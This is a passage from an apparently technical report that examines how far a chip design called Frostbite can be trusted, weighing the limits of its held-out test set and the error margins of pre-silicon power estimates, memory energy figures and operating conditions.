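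A bigger limitation is that the two sets are so similar. Quicksort is held out, but merge sort is in the search set, and the held-out convolution program has much in common with matrix multiplication. The held-out score is good evidence that Frostbite works on other small programs of these five kinds, but much weaker evidence about a database or a web browser, which runs far more code and has far more data than a quad can hold.

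### How accurate pre-silicon power estimates are

Engineers estimate a chip's power before manufacture by simulating a program on the circuit and recording how often each wire switches. A tool works out each wire's capacitance from its length and position in the layout, then calculates the switching power from the αCV² formula and the clock rate. It adds up the power of the wires and gates, including leakage. *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (Atienza, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers often treat this gate-level analysis as the reference for other methods, but that it can take hours or days for a single block.

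Faster methods leave out detail. McPAT, a widely used model, estimates power from events such as cache reads, without simulating individual gates. Gate-level analysis before layout uses the real gates but relies on estimates of the wiring. *ATLAS* (2025) tries to solve this problem with machine learning.

| Estimate | Compared with | Error |
|---|---|---|
| McPAT | Measured power | Up to 40%, according to Atienza and colleagues |
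| Gates without layout | Estimate from the layout | More than 25%, according to *ATLAS* |
| Frostbite's fast power model, after refinement | Probably a detailed analysis | Below 5%, according to ITBear |

Only the McPAT figure comes from a comparison with real chips. If Frostbite's estimates were as far off as McPAT's worst, and the errors went in opposite directions, the quad would draw 1.4 times its estimated power and the reference core 0.6 times its own. Frostbite's advantage would then fall from 4.59 times to about 2.0 times. Since Frostbite has a complete layout, its error should be much smaller.

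Memory energy is harder to estimate than logic energy. Chip designers usually get memories as finished blocks and rely on the supplier's figures for each read and write, but the real energy also depends on the data and the order of accesses. *HADES* (2026) describes a small search chip for which the supplier's library had no power model of the memory. Estimates of the memory's energy ranged from 0.41 to 0.83 nanojoules per search, and two random sequences of accesses gave results about 40% apart. In Frostbite, memory uses 38% of a quad's energy. If the true figure for memory were 40% higher and the reference core's estimate were exact, Frostbite's advantage would fall from 4.59 to 4.0 times.

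The operating conditions must match as well. Fu and colleagues designed their cores to meet timing at 0.72 volts and 125°C but estimated power at 0.80 volts and 25°C. This is normal practice, and they treated every core the same way. If Architect Labs had estimated the quad at 0.72 volts and the reference core at 0.80, the voltage difference alone would have made the reference core's switching energy look 23% higher.

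Even with manufactured chips, a fair test would need to measure several of each design. *SALSy* (2023) reports that chips made from the same layout leaked different amounts of current because of small variations in manufacturing.

The effects of these possible errors multiply. If the reference core lacked vector code on the five array programs and the quad's memory used 40% more energy than estimated, correcting for both would lower the held-out average from 3.83 to about 2.3. The rest of the gain would disappear only if the reference core also wasted more than half its energy on the average program, through poor compilation or a badly chosen clock rate.
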